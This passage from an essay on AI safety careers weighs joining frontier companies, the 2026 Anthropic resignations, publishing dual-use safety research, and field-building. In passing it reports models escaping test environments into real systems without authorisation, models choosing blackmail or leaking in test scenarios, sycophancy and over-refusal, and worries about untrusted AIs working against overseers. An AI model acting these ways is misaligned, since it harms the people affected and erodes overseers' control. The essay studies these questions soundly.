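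The job can also change. 80,000 Hours have heard of companies suggesting that applicants for risk-reducing roles try out for other roles instead. An engineer who moves from a safety team to a product team needs a new estimate, because the first exception no longer covers her.

80,000 Hours discloses that its largest funder was co-founded by Karnofsky, whose wife is Anthropic's president. It also advertises jobs at these companies, a practice that other people in the field dispute. These interests don't make the distinction between jobs wrong, but they give more reason for caution about the wider exception, where the answer depends on how much one trusts a particular company.

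### Carlsmith's case for joining Anthropic

Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025) is an unusually full public account of one such decision. Carlsmith had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy studying how dangerous advanced AI might be. The argument has several premises, some more important than others.

The first is that the work could be valuable. Carlsmith gives several reasons to work on an AI's instructions even if disobedient AIs are the main danger. An AI can cause a disaster by following its instructions too literally, as happened with King Midas's wish. There are also many cases between full obedience and outright defiance, and some of the risk may lie in them. The instructions could also affect how easily people can use AI to seize power. Carlsmith thinks his background suits this work and expects to learn a lot from seeing frontier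 development up close.

Carlsmith next claims that Anthropic does more good than harm in expectation. He lists things that frontier companies are well placed to do and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do, such as publishing evidence of alarming behaviour in its models and supporting good regulation. He thinks these outweigh its contribution to the race, and he feels worse when he imagines the current AI landscape without Anthropic. He acknowledges a weakness in this thought experiment, which is that without Anthropic its staff would be doing something else, and many might be strengthening nonprofits or governments. He says he is less sure of his conclusion than he would like to be.

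Carlsmith says that whether Anthropic does net good doesn't decide whether he should work there, as long as his own work would do net good. He knows people who work on safety at institutions he considers much more likely than Anthropic to do net harm, and he thinks their choice to work there is morally right and has good effects.

Carlsmith also responds to people who think the priority should be restraint, meaning ways to slow or stop frontier development, and that it should be worked on from outside the companies. He agrees that some form of restraint is extremely important, but replies that most plans for it are meant to buy time to learn how to make AI safe, and somebody has to do that work. He adds that insiders can help with restraint too, for instance by producing credible evidence of danger.

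Carlsmith accepts some drawbacks of working at Anthropic. The company already employs a large share of the people who work on AI safety, which encourages groupthink and leaves the field exposed if the company goes wrong. He admits that joining makes this worse. Working there could also limit what he can say. He negotiated an arrangement that lets him publish on AI without the company's approval unless he is writing about his work there, but he still expects informal pressure.

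Carlsmith thinks that neither Anthropic nor anybody else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He describes the best available plan as getting lucky or having AIs solve the problem. People would be lucky if controlling a superintelligence turned out not to require rapid scientific advances. Otherwise they would have to rely on somewhat weaker AIs to make those advances. They would have little experience with these AIs, would struggle to check their work and couldn't be sure that the AIs weren't working against them. They also couldn't learn by trial and error from the failures that matter most, because they might not survive one.

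Carlsmith concludes that the benefits of superintelligence, including the medical ones, don't currently justify the risk of building it. He thinks the only viable excuse is that somebody else would build it anyway, and that a wiser and better coordinated world would forbid every current company, including Anthropic, from trying. But he doesn't think it follows that Anthropic should stop on its own, since some competitors appear determined to continue whatever anyone else does.

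This position is consistent. A doctor can think a war should never have started and still be right to work in a field hospital. But the comparison helps Carlsmith only if his job is like the doctor's, so his argument depends more on the claim about his own work than on the claim about Anthropic.

### Replies to Carlsmith

One commenter on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective altruism, wrote that Carlsmith's post reads as a full justification for *not* working at Anthropic. Another replied that Carlsmith gives the objections less weight than the critic does, which seems fair. The critic made a better point that Carlsmith could instead have worked for an international treaty to restrain all the AI companies, as a lobbyist, a diplomat or a public communicator.

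Carlsmith's post shows that working at Anthropic can be defensible, but it doesn't establish whether the job was the best thing he could have done. He chose not to explain how it compares with his other options, and he says that much of his uncertainty is about that comparison. For the engineer, the company job was worth +1 compared with retail but only +0.2 compared with the government institute, and Carlsmith's post includes only the first kind of comparison.

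A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* questioned whether insiders do much to promote restraint. The commenter wrote that many Anthropic employees seem to share Carlsmith's view that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everybody, but that the company's lobbying shows little sign of that view. The commenter suggested that employees press the policy team to explain what it tells governments.

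Something similar happened on a larger scale the following summer. *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 letter that called for the capacity to slow automated AI research, had 1,134 signers when akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI and 191 at Google. In September Amodei called for slower progress in capabilities. This is weak evidence that employees have influence, because he gives the speed of recent progress as a reason and might have reached the same view without them.

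Readers on both sites also asked when Anthropic ought to drop out of the race, since Carlsmith thinks that such a time may come. One wondered whether investors would replace Amodei if he tried. Another replied that, as far as they knew, an independent trust controlled three of the five board seats in late 2024, so investors alone couldn't remove him, though a large enough majority of shareholders might be able to change the trust's powers first. This matters for Carlsmith's second premise, because the most valuable things a careful company could do are also the ones its shareholders would most want to prevent. (Commenters criticised him for accepting shares in the company as well.)

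### Karnofsky on what an insider could do

Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, has been more specific about what careful people inside a company would be there to decide. One of Carlsmith's readers quoted an exchange in which Rob Wiblin asked Karnofsky how capable an AI would have to become before Anthropic stopped. Speaking for himself, Karnofsky answered that the decision wouldn't depend on capability alone. He would see no good reason to pause, however capable the AI was, if there were a strong case that it wasn't trying to take over. But if it could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would stop and do safety research.

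In the middle case, nobody can tell whether the AI is dangerous. Karnofsky would then ask what a pause could accomplish. If the company announced that it was stopping because its own AI wasn't safe, that might create the political will for serious regulation or lead other companies to stop. The company might also get laughed at while other companies kept going. He would ask the policy team, and people who know the other companies, which was more likely.

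There is a reasonable case for working inside a frontier AI company. Employees see evidence about unreleased models that outsiders don't, and a company that gives up a lead worth billions is harder to dismiss than a campaigner. If the decision to give up that lead could affect whether humanity survives, even a small improvement in how a company makes it would justify devoting a career to it.

But the uncertain case is also the likely one, since methods for finding out what an AI wants are imperfect. And it is dangerous to let people in the middle of a race judge what a pause would accomplish, because they can nearly always say that the others wouldn't stop. A company that reasons this way every time will never pause, even if each decision looks sensible. Two people who left Anthropic in 2026 raised versions of this worry.

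### The resignations of 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model gains most of its general knowledge and ability. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that both companies had announced that summer that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Coxon left the industry and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

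Coxon's argument, as summarised in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), is that the companies' safety work is inadequate to the pressure it operates under, not that it is fake. Researchers see the danger but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. Coxon also thinks private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone.

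Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger, who stayed at the company, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to find one. Huamani reports that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon.

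Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but they did disagree about a factual question, whether Anthropic is one of the companies behaving irresponsibly. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) reports that Amodei insisted in a television interview that Coxon's concerns weren't primarily about Anthropic. Coxon disavowed that reading almost immediately. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) therefore goes too far when it infers from Amodei's statement of agreement that the disagreement "was never about the facts".

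The difference between Coxon and Hubinger may come more from their jobs than from their beliefs about AI. The formula from the previous section, $s - d \times c$, shows why. Suppose a pretraining researcher does no safety work and speeds up AI by five days, ten times as much as the safety engineer. If $c$, the harm from each day, is 4, the pretraining job scores 0 − 5 × 4 = −20, while the safety job scores 3 − 0.5 × 4 = +1. Even if two people agree about everything, including the chance of extinction, it could be right for one to leave and the other to stay. Under the 80,000 Hours rule, too, pretraining is the clearest example of work to avoid, and alignment research is the first exception.

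Shaya Zarkesh's reasons were more about Anthropic in particular. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), Zarkesh describes joining the company in October 2024, researching how to train models to use computers, and later leading a team that built research infrastructure. Zarkesh left about three months before publishing the letter. One reason was a loss of confidence that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. Zarkesh thinks the company was founded on a sincere belief that the people building AI should include some who understood the danger and would make sacrifices to avoid it. Zarkesh also thinks Amodei cares immensely about the world, and does not accuse the company of bad faith.

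Zarkesh worries that if you believe your company is more likely than its rivals to do good, you will see keeping it ahead as an altruistic duty and find it easier to justify compromising on safety to do so. Zarkesh was disturbed by how strong the case had to be before the company would risk falling behind.

Some invented numbers show how this could happen among well-meaning people. Suppose the leaders believe that staying ahead reduces the risk by 100 units, and that two months of extra testing would have a 10 percent chance of losing them the lead. By their estimate, the delay adds 10 units of risk on average, so they reject any two-month test that would remove less than that. Now suppose they have overestimated how much safer they are than their rivals, and staying ahead reduces the risk by only 20 units. The delay then adds only 2 units, and they are wrongly rejecting every test that would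 remove between 2 and 10. Their error grows with each precaution they reject, because the lead reduces risk only if they take precautions their rivals wouldn't, yet they go on using the old figure.

Zarkesh sees this pattern in Anthropic's history. The company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing it forward as desirable. Carlsmith judged part of the same history more leniently a year earlier. He wrote that there is some evidence early investors thought Anthropic had committed to not pushing the frontier, and that breaking such a commitment would be bad. But he thinks the company took costly steps to hold back at first, which suggests its reluctance was real and that competition later overcame it.

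Carlsmith's distinction matters much more for judging the leaders' honesty than for predicting what they will do. If competition overcame their sincere reluctance once, it could do so again when the stakes are higher, so an applicant shouldn't count on the company's present intentions even if she believes they are sincere.

### Safer than its rivals, and safe enough

Anthropic's case for building powerful AI starts from the claim that somebody will build it anyway. Amodei argues that not building it would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, and that building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic has looked for a middle way, which he calls a race to the top. It tries to show that a careful company can succeed commercially, so that others have to compete on safety too. In November Amodei added that the danger depends on how developers train their models,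 how well they can look inside them, and whether they hold back a model when something seems wrong.

This argument requires only that Anthropic be safer than whoever would take its place. But as Mowshowitz (2026) says in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a company can be the best of the alternatives and still fall short of what the situation needs. Strengthening Anthropic might reduce the risk if it is safer than its rivals, but if it still isn't safe enough, the engineer's decision to join could encourage trust that it doesn't deserve.

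Mowshowitz thinks that opinions of Anthropic depend on how hard people believe it is to make AI safe. If it mainly takes care and excellent execution, Anthropic looks capable of it, though it would need to fix some of its operations. If it is much harder, the outlook looks grim whichever company leads, and helping a careful company win would do little good because its methods would fail too.

*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) describes a plan in which Anthropic races to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, pauses to do alignment research until its lead runs out, and then lets AI systems rapidly improve themselves, in the hope of taking some decisive action that ends the danger. CA23 infers this strategy from Anthropic's conduct, so the company might not accept the description. CA23 calls the strategy deeply flawed and objects, among other things, that Anthropic's lead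 will probably be less than a month.

If that is right, the pause in the middle of the plan would be worth very little. A month could be valuable if AIs were doing most of the research, but people would then have to check a month of very fast work by AIs they don't yet trust, which is Carlsmith's worry. And if a company races for years to gain only a few weeks for safety, it may well leave the world with less time to prepare overall.

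CA23 also concedes that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, and that commercial success is very useful for influencing policy. It allows that the strategy might be the best one if the risk of misalignment is negligible. But that defence is awkward for Anthropic, because its own head of alignment science puts the chance of human extinction from AI above 10 percent.

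Nate Soares (username So8res), a prominent critic of frontier AI development, has no confident answer to whether it is moral to build something that threatens everyone's life because you would do it more safely than the competition. But he is confident that anyone who takes on that responsibility must also do everything in their power to change the circumstances that force the choice. By that standard, a company that really regrets the AI race should be using its money and political influence to end it. An applicant can check which laws the company supports and what it has given up to get them passed.

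### Why people with similar fears chose differently

Carlsmith puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 percent. Coxon gave no figure in the posts that Huamani and Stanciuc quote, but Hubinger thought Coxon had described the danger correctly. Hubinger and Carlsmith also agree that nobody has an adequate plan. So differing views of the risk don't explain who stayed and who left.

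Carlsmith and Zarkesh differ somewhat more about the company. Carlsmith thought in 2025 that Anthropic did net good, but was less sure than he wanted to be. Zarkesh left in 2026 no longer confident that it did. The gap could be as small as one of them putting the probability of net good at 60 percent and the other at 50. It matters more for Zarkesh's job than for Carlsmith's. Building research infrastructure makes the whole company more productive, so whether that work does good depends mostly on whether the company does. Carlsmith was hired for one project, and thinks it could be worth doing even at a company that does net harm.

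Coxon and Carlsmith also agree on part of the ethical question. Coxon objects to private companies making this decision alone. Carlsmith agrees that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk, but still went to work for one. They disagree about whether someone who thinks an arrangement is wrong may take part in it to make it less dangerous.

People's alternatives probably explain a good deal of their choices, but very little about those alternatives is public. Carlsmith deliberately left his out, and a few posts on X don't cover what Hubinger would do if he left. Two people with identical views about Anthropic could both be right to choose differently if one had an excellent offer elsewhere and the other had none.

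These cases also can't show how most employees think. People who leave for a better salary or to look after a parent don't usually publish a letter about it, and neither do most people who stay. Zarkesh says that few people leave Anthropic. Two resignations don't outweigh the 533 employees who signed the July letter and were still working there, but the signers aren't a representative sample either, because signing is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning. Contracts may have kept other critics quiet. Until 2024, OpenAI used financial pressure to stop departing staff from criticising it, and Carlsmith notes that Anthropic also had secret non-disparagement agreements, which it has since dropped.

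Coxon's resignation therefore gives the engineer much weaker evidence against a safety job than against a pretraining job. The engineer should not decide mainly by how frightened insiders are. If she doubled her estimate of the danger, the good done by safety work and the harm done by acceleration might both double, and the better offer would stay the same. Her answer should change if she came to think the problem was too hard for the kind of safety work she would be doing, because $s$ would then shrink while $c$ might not, and the government institute would start to look better.

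## Publishing safety research that may also speed up AI

Whichever AI job the engineer takes, she will eventually have to decide who gets to see her results. Suppose her team finds a way to train a model to admit when it has cut corners on a task. Publishing the method could help every company build more honest models and also sell more of them.

### How publication and secrecy can each raise the risk

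People will give more work to a model that reports its mistakes, and some of the extra revenue would pay for developing more powerful models. Publication would also give the method to every competitor, including the careless ones, and show them which line of research is worth following. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this kind of risk, which comes from spreading true information, an "information hazard".

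An effective safety method can also do harm if it leads a company to release a model it would otherwise have withheld. Suppose a company holds back a model because releasing it would carry a 2 percent chance of disaster. A new safety method halves that chance, so the company releases the model. This raises the risk to everybody else from zero to 1 percent.

Keeping the method secret could also raise the risk, because outsiders can't find mistakes in work they haven't seen. Wang and colleagues could find the flaw in R-Judge's headline metric because its makers had published the data and the scoring code. Wang and colleagues also caught a mistake of their own. Across seven models, those better at recognising safe behaviour seemed more willing to carry out harmful tasks (a rank correlation of −0.64), but across 18 models there was almost no correlation (+0.02). A company that had acted on the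 first figure in private might never have learned that it was a fluke. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that several of the most-cited benchmarks for AI agents needed substantial correction when independent researchers re-checked them.

Other developers also can't use a secret method to make their models safer. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* adds that when companies disclose how they reduce risks, outsiders can hold them accountable and track whether the methods are improving. But published work may go unused. In interviews for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), people who build safety benchmarks often didn't know whether anybody was using theirs.

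### The dispute over RLHF

RLHF (training on people's ratings) is the main example of a safety method that became commercially valuable. Christiano first wrote about it in 2015 and started working on it at OpenAI in 2017. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have people judge its actions and train it to take the ones they rate highly. He expected simple versions to run into serious trouble, because people are bad at judging consequences and an AI could turn on them too quickly for anyone to correct it. But most researchers he talked to thought human ratings were too expensive to use, so they had no interest in those deeper problems. He wanted to get the basic version working so that people would start trying to solve them.

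Christiano defended research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, published about two months after ChatGPT came out. Critics argued that RLHF had made AI more profitable. He replied that it didn't yet matter much to revenue, that companies could get nearly the same results by having models imitate good answers, and that somebody would have developed RLHF anyway once it became valuable. Critics also argued that RLHF hides problems that need a deeper solution. He replied that companies without RLHF would try "a thousand other hacks" before looking for one. He said that keeping AI unhelpful to slow its development was like opposing improvements to the tax code so that people will hate taxes more.

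The commenter who credited ChatGPT with $10 billion of extra investment thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, which OpenAI had released two and a half years earlier. Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and most people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought they would have noticed soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out.

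OpenAI came close to running a natural experiment when it trained one earlier model to imitate the answers that reviewers had rated highest and another with full RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the RLHF model was only modestly better. Another commenter, who had tried to hold conversations with the first model, found ChatGPT much better. But the two models may also have had different training data. The critic then pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was hostile to some users and reportedly trained without RLHF. Somebody replied that the chatbot also repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF didn't, so Microsoft had probably just trained it badly.

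Christiano guessed that powerful AI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT. The critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks, partly because ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. If a year of lost preparation raises the risk by one percentage point, as in the earlier example, ChatGPT raised it by about 0.05 points using the middle of Christiano's range, or about 0.23 using the middle of the critic's. RLHF is responsible for only part of that increase, so even on the critic's estimate, RLHF research did net good if it lowered the risk by a quarter of a percentage point.

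Neither of them put a number on that benefit. Christiano argued that RLHF was useful because harder methods build on it. One of these is debate, in which AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. But he admitted that he had expected these methods to work on much smaller models, and had been wrong by a factor of about a hundred. Researchers could therefore have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF and worked on other things in the meantime. This seems to me a better objection than the one about ChatGPT, because it reduces the benefit without depending on a theory of why ChatGPT became popular.

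Later evidence supports parts of both positions. By mid-2023 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were all using RLHF in their main chatbots. That fits Christiano's claim that RLHF was coming anyway, and also the critic's claim that it removed an obstacle to selling chatbots. *Safetywashing* compared chat models, which companies have tuned for conversation, with untuned base models. On MT-Bench, a test of whether a model gives answers people prefer, some of the best base models beat many chat models. This favours Christiano because it suggests the underlying model matters more than the tuning. But another of his commenters suspected that RLHF does more to prevent bad answers than to produce good ones. Preventing bad answers matters a lot to a company deciding whether to release a chatbot.

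In the same comparison, chat models had the side effect of a calibration error (the mismatch between confidence and accuracy) that was 11.5 percent higher on average. More capable chat models were also more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, but base models showed nearly the same trend, so RLHF can't be the whole explanation.

### Safety scores and general capability

A researcher might try to tell whether her work is really about safety by looking at how safety scores change as models improve. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues gave 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The score was the weighted combination of test results that captured the most variation between models, about 71 percent. They then measured how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability. A correlation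 of 100 percent means the rankings are identical, and −100 percent means they are reversed, with the most capable model ranked least safe.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 33% |
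| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists tricks for getting around safeguards | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just echo the user's view | −67% |
| WMDP (cybersecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for cyberattacks | −86% |

For comparison, the ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely track general capability.

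Later studies complicate this without overturning it. Desai, Truong and colleagues tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026). Scores on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more closely with capability than with scores on other benchmarks with the same label. Tests of refusal were an exception. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, which is a separate problem from how capable they are. Wang and colleagues found that models with more general knowledge were somewhat more likely to choose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safe behaviour).

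These correlations don't show whether publishing a particular paper does net good, because they compare different models, while a paper changes what people can do with a model. Height and vocabulary rise together among children, but teaching a child new words doesn't make her taller. Similarly, a method that raises a model's TruthfulQA score needn't make it more capable. A high correlation does suggest that the problem will shrink as models improve, so solving it now has less counterfactual benefit. In the earlier formula, that lowers $s$, the direct risk reduction, but doesn't raise $d$, the number of days by which the work speeds up AI.

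A paper can do harm even if the safety measure it improves correlates only weakly with general capabilities. For example, better resistance to jailbreaks could let a company sell a dangerous model that it otherwise couldn't. Conversely, one of Ren's co-authors grants in *The bitter lesson for AI safety research* that even a high correlation can matter little if strong and weak models score almost the same, because targeted safety work then has plenty of room to improve the scores.

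The engineer would learn more by applying her method to one model and measuring its safety and its capability before and after. Ren and colleagues warn that researchers often abandon this control when a benchmark becomes popular, but she can still use it on her own work. *Beyond the Leaderboard* gives an encouraging example, in which training agents specifically for safety made them much less vulnerable than general improvements in capability would predict. This test still doesn't account for investors, competitors or release decisions, which were the main subjects of the RLHF dispute.

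### The unilateralist's curse

Even if the engineer weighs all this well, she may not be the only person who can publish. Her co-authors have the same result, and other teams may be close to it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that when several people can each act alone, harmful acts happen too often, even if everybody means well.

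Let $V$ be the true value of publishing, which nobody knows. Each person's estimate is $V$ plus a random error, and each publishes if their estimate is above zero. Suppose $V = -1$, so publishing is harmful, and the errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A person publishes by mistake only if their error is greater than +1, which has a probability $p$ of about 16 percent. If $N$ people judge independently, the chance that at least one publishes is

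$$P = 1-(1-p)^N$$

With ten people, the chance that all of them hold back is $0.841^{10}$, or about 18 percent, so there is about an 82 percent chance that someone publishes the result. With four people, the chance of publication is already about 50 percent. Nobody in this model is selfish or biased towards publishing, but the outcome is bad because the most optimistic person decides for everyone.

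Bostrom and colleagues suggest a possible example from the history of the atomic bomb. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could set off an enormously powerful chain reaction, and decided to tell nobody. Other physicists may have done the same. When war broke out, Rotblat began to fear a German bomb and told colleagues, which started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded he had overestimated the German threat.

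The calculation assumes that people's errors are independent. Safety researchers read the same arguments and often work for the same few companies, so their errors probably overlap. If all ten made exactly the same error, the chance of publication would fall back to 16 percent, but consulting the other nine would not help.

The curse applies much less to taking a job. The engineer can't join a company on her judgment alone, because the company must also decide to hire her. In the model, an act also has the same value whoever does it, whereas the value of a job depends heavily on who takes it. But the company's agreement is weak protection, because the company hires people for its own benefit and can keep making offers until someone accepts. A harmful job will therefore tend to go to somebody who thinks well of it.

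### Remedies, and the danger of a veto

Everyone who has the result could share and discuss their evidence, but they may still disagree. If the result is an information hazard, sharing the evidence may itself be harmful.

A person who can't consult the others can still consider what it would mean if she were the most optimistic of them, and publish only if her estimate is well above zero, by a margin that depends on the number of people. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if true values also follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, each of four people should publish only when their estimate exceeds 1. In the example where $V = -1$, this cuts the chance of harmful publication from 50 percent to about 9 percent. It also lowers the chance that a good result with $V = +1$ is published, from almost 100 percent to 94 percent.

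The group can also decide together. If ten people with independent errors vote and publish only if at least six are in favour, the chance of publishing the harmful result falls to about 0.2 percent. If they can't hold a vote, each can try to predict how it would go. They can also defer to an institution. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. The pause held until scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar in February 1975.

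Requiring everybody's consent would replace one error with the opposite one, because the most pessimistic person would decide for everyone. Suppose publishing is good, with $V = +1$, and any of ten people can block it. Each has a 16 percent chance of wrongly objecting, so at least one objects 82 percent of the time. A lab with this rule would leave most of its moderately useful results unpublished.

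Deferring to the group can also protect the wrong people. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the imagined vote could include outsiders. An earlier version of their paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), also concedes that their principle could help groups that are already powerful to act together. If an employee of an AI company has evidence that a model is dangerous, a vote among colleagues who own shares in the company is a poor test of whether the public should know. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* observes that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop somebody else from acting.

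### Full publication, delay, limited sharing or silence

The engineer can choose how much to release, when and to whom, and her choice can change whether her result does more good than harm. Suppose that publishing her method in full would do 6 units of good through safer models but bring AI forward by two days. If each day does 4 units of harm, as in the earlier central estimate, the total is 6 − 8 = −2. If she instead shares it only with safety teams at a few companies and with the government institute, it might do 4 units of good and bring AI forward by half a day, for a total of 4 − 2 = +2. Even with a 25 percent chance that the method leaks and has the same effect as full publication, the expected total from limited sharing is +1.

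If each day of acceleration does only 1 unit of harm, full publication scores +4 and limited sharing at most about +3.6, so she should publish. Full publication is also most likely to expose mistakes and reach people she has never heard of. It suits most ordinary safety research, which does little to speed up AI. One of the experts 80,000 Hours surveyed recommends discussing a project beforehand if it might remove an obstacle to AGI, but expects that going ahead will usually be right when the project is aimed at alignment.

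She can also publish a finding but withhold the details of how to reproduce the behaviour it describes. If her team shows that a popular model deceives its users, the public needs the evidence more than those details. But other researchers can't fully check the claim without them, so she would have to give trusted outsiders access to the withheld details.

Delay makes sense when someone can use the time, for example to fix a weakness before attackers learn about it. It gains little if another team is about to publish the same thing. A researcher who waits can still publish next year, but she can't withdraw what she has already published. Companies sometimes delay releasing models too. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google was withholding its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being and giving access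 to a limited group. Google can still change who uses a model that runs on its own computers, but a researcher can't control who uses a method once people have read it.

It is best not to publish a result that would speed up AI a lot, has little use in safety work and is unlikely to occur to anyone else soon. A cheaper way to train large models, found by accident during a safety project, might qualify. The expert in the 80,000 Hours survey who favours closed research says, "Closed is cooperating. Open is defecting." Another thinks that publishing work on the main obstacles to AGI is probably harmful, but warns that secrecy can fail and can also deprive the field of the safety benefits. If the engineer withholds a result, she should write down her reasons and a date to reconsider them, because they no longer hold once somebody else publishes the same idea.

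## Recruiting and advising other people

The engineer could also spend her time on other people's careers by teaching a course, running a fellowship or advising students. This is field-building, which means recruiting, training, funding or advising people so that more of them work on AI safety. It looks like a way around sign uncertainty, because someone who can't tell which projects help can bring capable people into the field now and let them choose later, when everybody knows more.

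Luke Muehlhauser, of the funder Open Philanthropy, wrote that whenever he investigated an AI-related project for its long-run effects, he found it "nearly as likely to be net-negative as net-positive". He was therefore stuck doing almost entirely "meta" work, such as creating knowledge and talent pipelines. People discussing the remark on the EA Forum added that he worked mainly on governance and probably still thought existing direct work was better than nothing.

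### What it is worth to decide later

Suppose a student could take a job in AI safety that is equally likely to turn out to be worth +10 or −10. If she has to commit today, the average is zero. If she can first find out which it is, she takes the job only in the good case, and the average rises to +5. If what she finds out is right only 60 percent of the time, the average is +1. If she would take the job whatever she found out, because her friends work there and the pay is good, the average is still zero.

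Deferring the choice helps only if recruits will know more later and will still be free to act on it. Both conditions are doubtful, because recruits may lose their concerns once they work at an AI company and may not have much time to learn. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (Bergal, 2026) guessed that half the people who start in the next year will never catch up with AI systems at AI research. Bergal is more optimistic about timing and replied that even some university students do useful work within a year.

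Ryan Kidd, who co-directs the research fellowship MATS, responds to uncertainty by supporting many different theories of how to make AI safe. In The Cognitive Revolution's January 2026 interview *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, he compares MATS to an index fund for this reason. This approach protects MATS if one of those theories is wrong, but not against a mistake that affects all of them, such as underestimating how many fellows will later use their skills to make AI more powerful.

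### How a talent pipeline can do net harm

Bergal, who helps run the field-building grants at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gives the usual argument for field-building. If you persuade one equally talented friend to spend a career on a problem, you nearly double your lifetime impact. But if the work does harm, recruiting your friend nearly doubles the harm too. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* accepts that anyone who thinks most current safety work is harmful has a valid reason to avoid field-building, though they could still recruit for the parts they believe in.

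The average can also be negative when most recruits do useful work. Suppose a fellowship brings 100 people into AI who would otherwise have done something unrelated. As in the earlier examples, each one who takes a safety job scores +1, and each one who moves to pretraining at a frontier company scores −20. If four move to pretraining and the other 96 take safety jobs, the total is 96 − 80 = +16. If five move to pretraining, the total is 95 − 100 = −5, so the fellowship does net harm even though 95 percent of its alumni work in AI safety.

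Most capabilities researchers do much less harm than that. An average one scores about −0.25, using the earlier estimate of an hour and a half of acceleration a year. At that score, 80 of the 100 fellows would have to leave for capabilities work to bring the fellowship's net effect down to zero.

MATS has made its own estimates of how many capabilities researchers one safety researcher offsets. Kidd (2023), in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, valued one additional typical MATS scholar working on safety at 5 to 10 typical capabilities researchers, arguing that safety has more easy problems left and that most capabilities researchers work on unimportant things like image generation. A commenter on Bergal's essay, apparently from MATS, now thinks the number is about 100.

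These estimates are for typical capabilities researchers, and people from a selective fellowship may not be typical. If they join the small group who do much of the work at the frontier, −20 may be more accurate than −0.25.

Kidd has a better argument, based on what scholars would have done otherwise. The typical MATS scholar in 2023 was a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, maths or physics, and Kidd thinks most would have gone into AI anyway. In the example, moving somebody from pretraining to safety is worth 21 points, more than enough to offset one recruit who goes into pretraining. MATS also tried to discourage people who only wanted a job in AI by paying less than an industry internship and asking applicants hard questions about safety.

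Another commenter defended MATS by pointing to the ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 to each group, the ratio improves from 10:1 to 7:1. But a better ratio doesn't guarantee a better outcome. With the −20 figure, the 500 added capabilities researchers would do 10,000 points of harm, and the 500 added safety researchers only 500 points of good.

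### Where the recruits go

MATS publishes more about its alumni than most programmes. The *MATS alumni impact analysis* (2024) surveyed people from its first four cohorts. Of the 72 who replied, 49 percent were working or interning on alignment or control, and another 29 percent were doing alignment research independently. Only one person (1.4 percent) worked on capabilities.

Those 72 were just 46 percent of the alumni, so about 85 people didn't answer. If one in ten of them worked on capabilities, the true share would be about 6 percent. A correction to the analysis shows how easily a survey can miss such people. It lists three alumni who chose "capabilities" to describe their work, two of whom replied too late to be in the statistics. One of the three was on Anthropic's pretraining team and another did "alignment and pretraining" there. (The third was working on startups meant to improve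 AI safety.)

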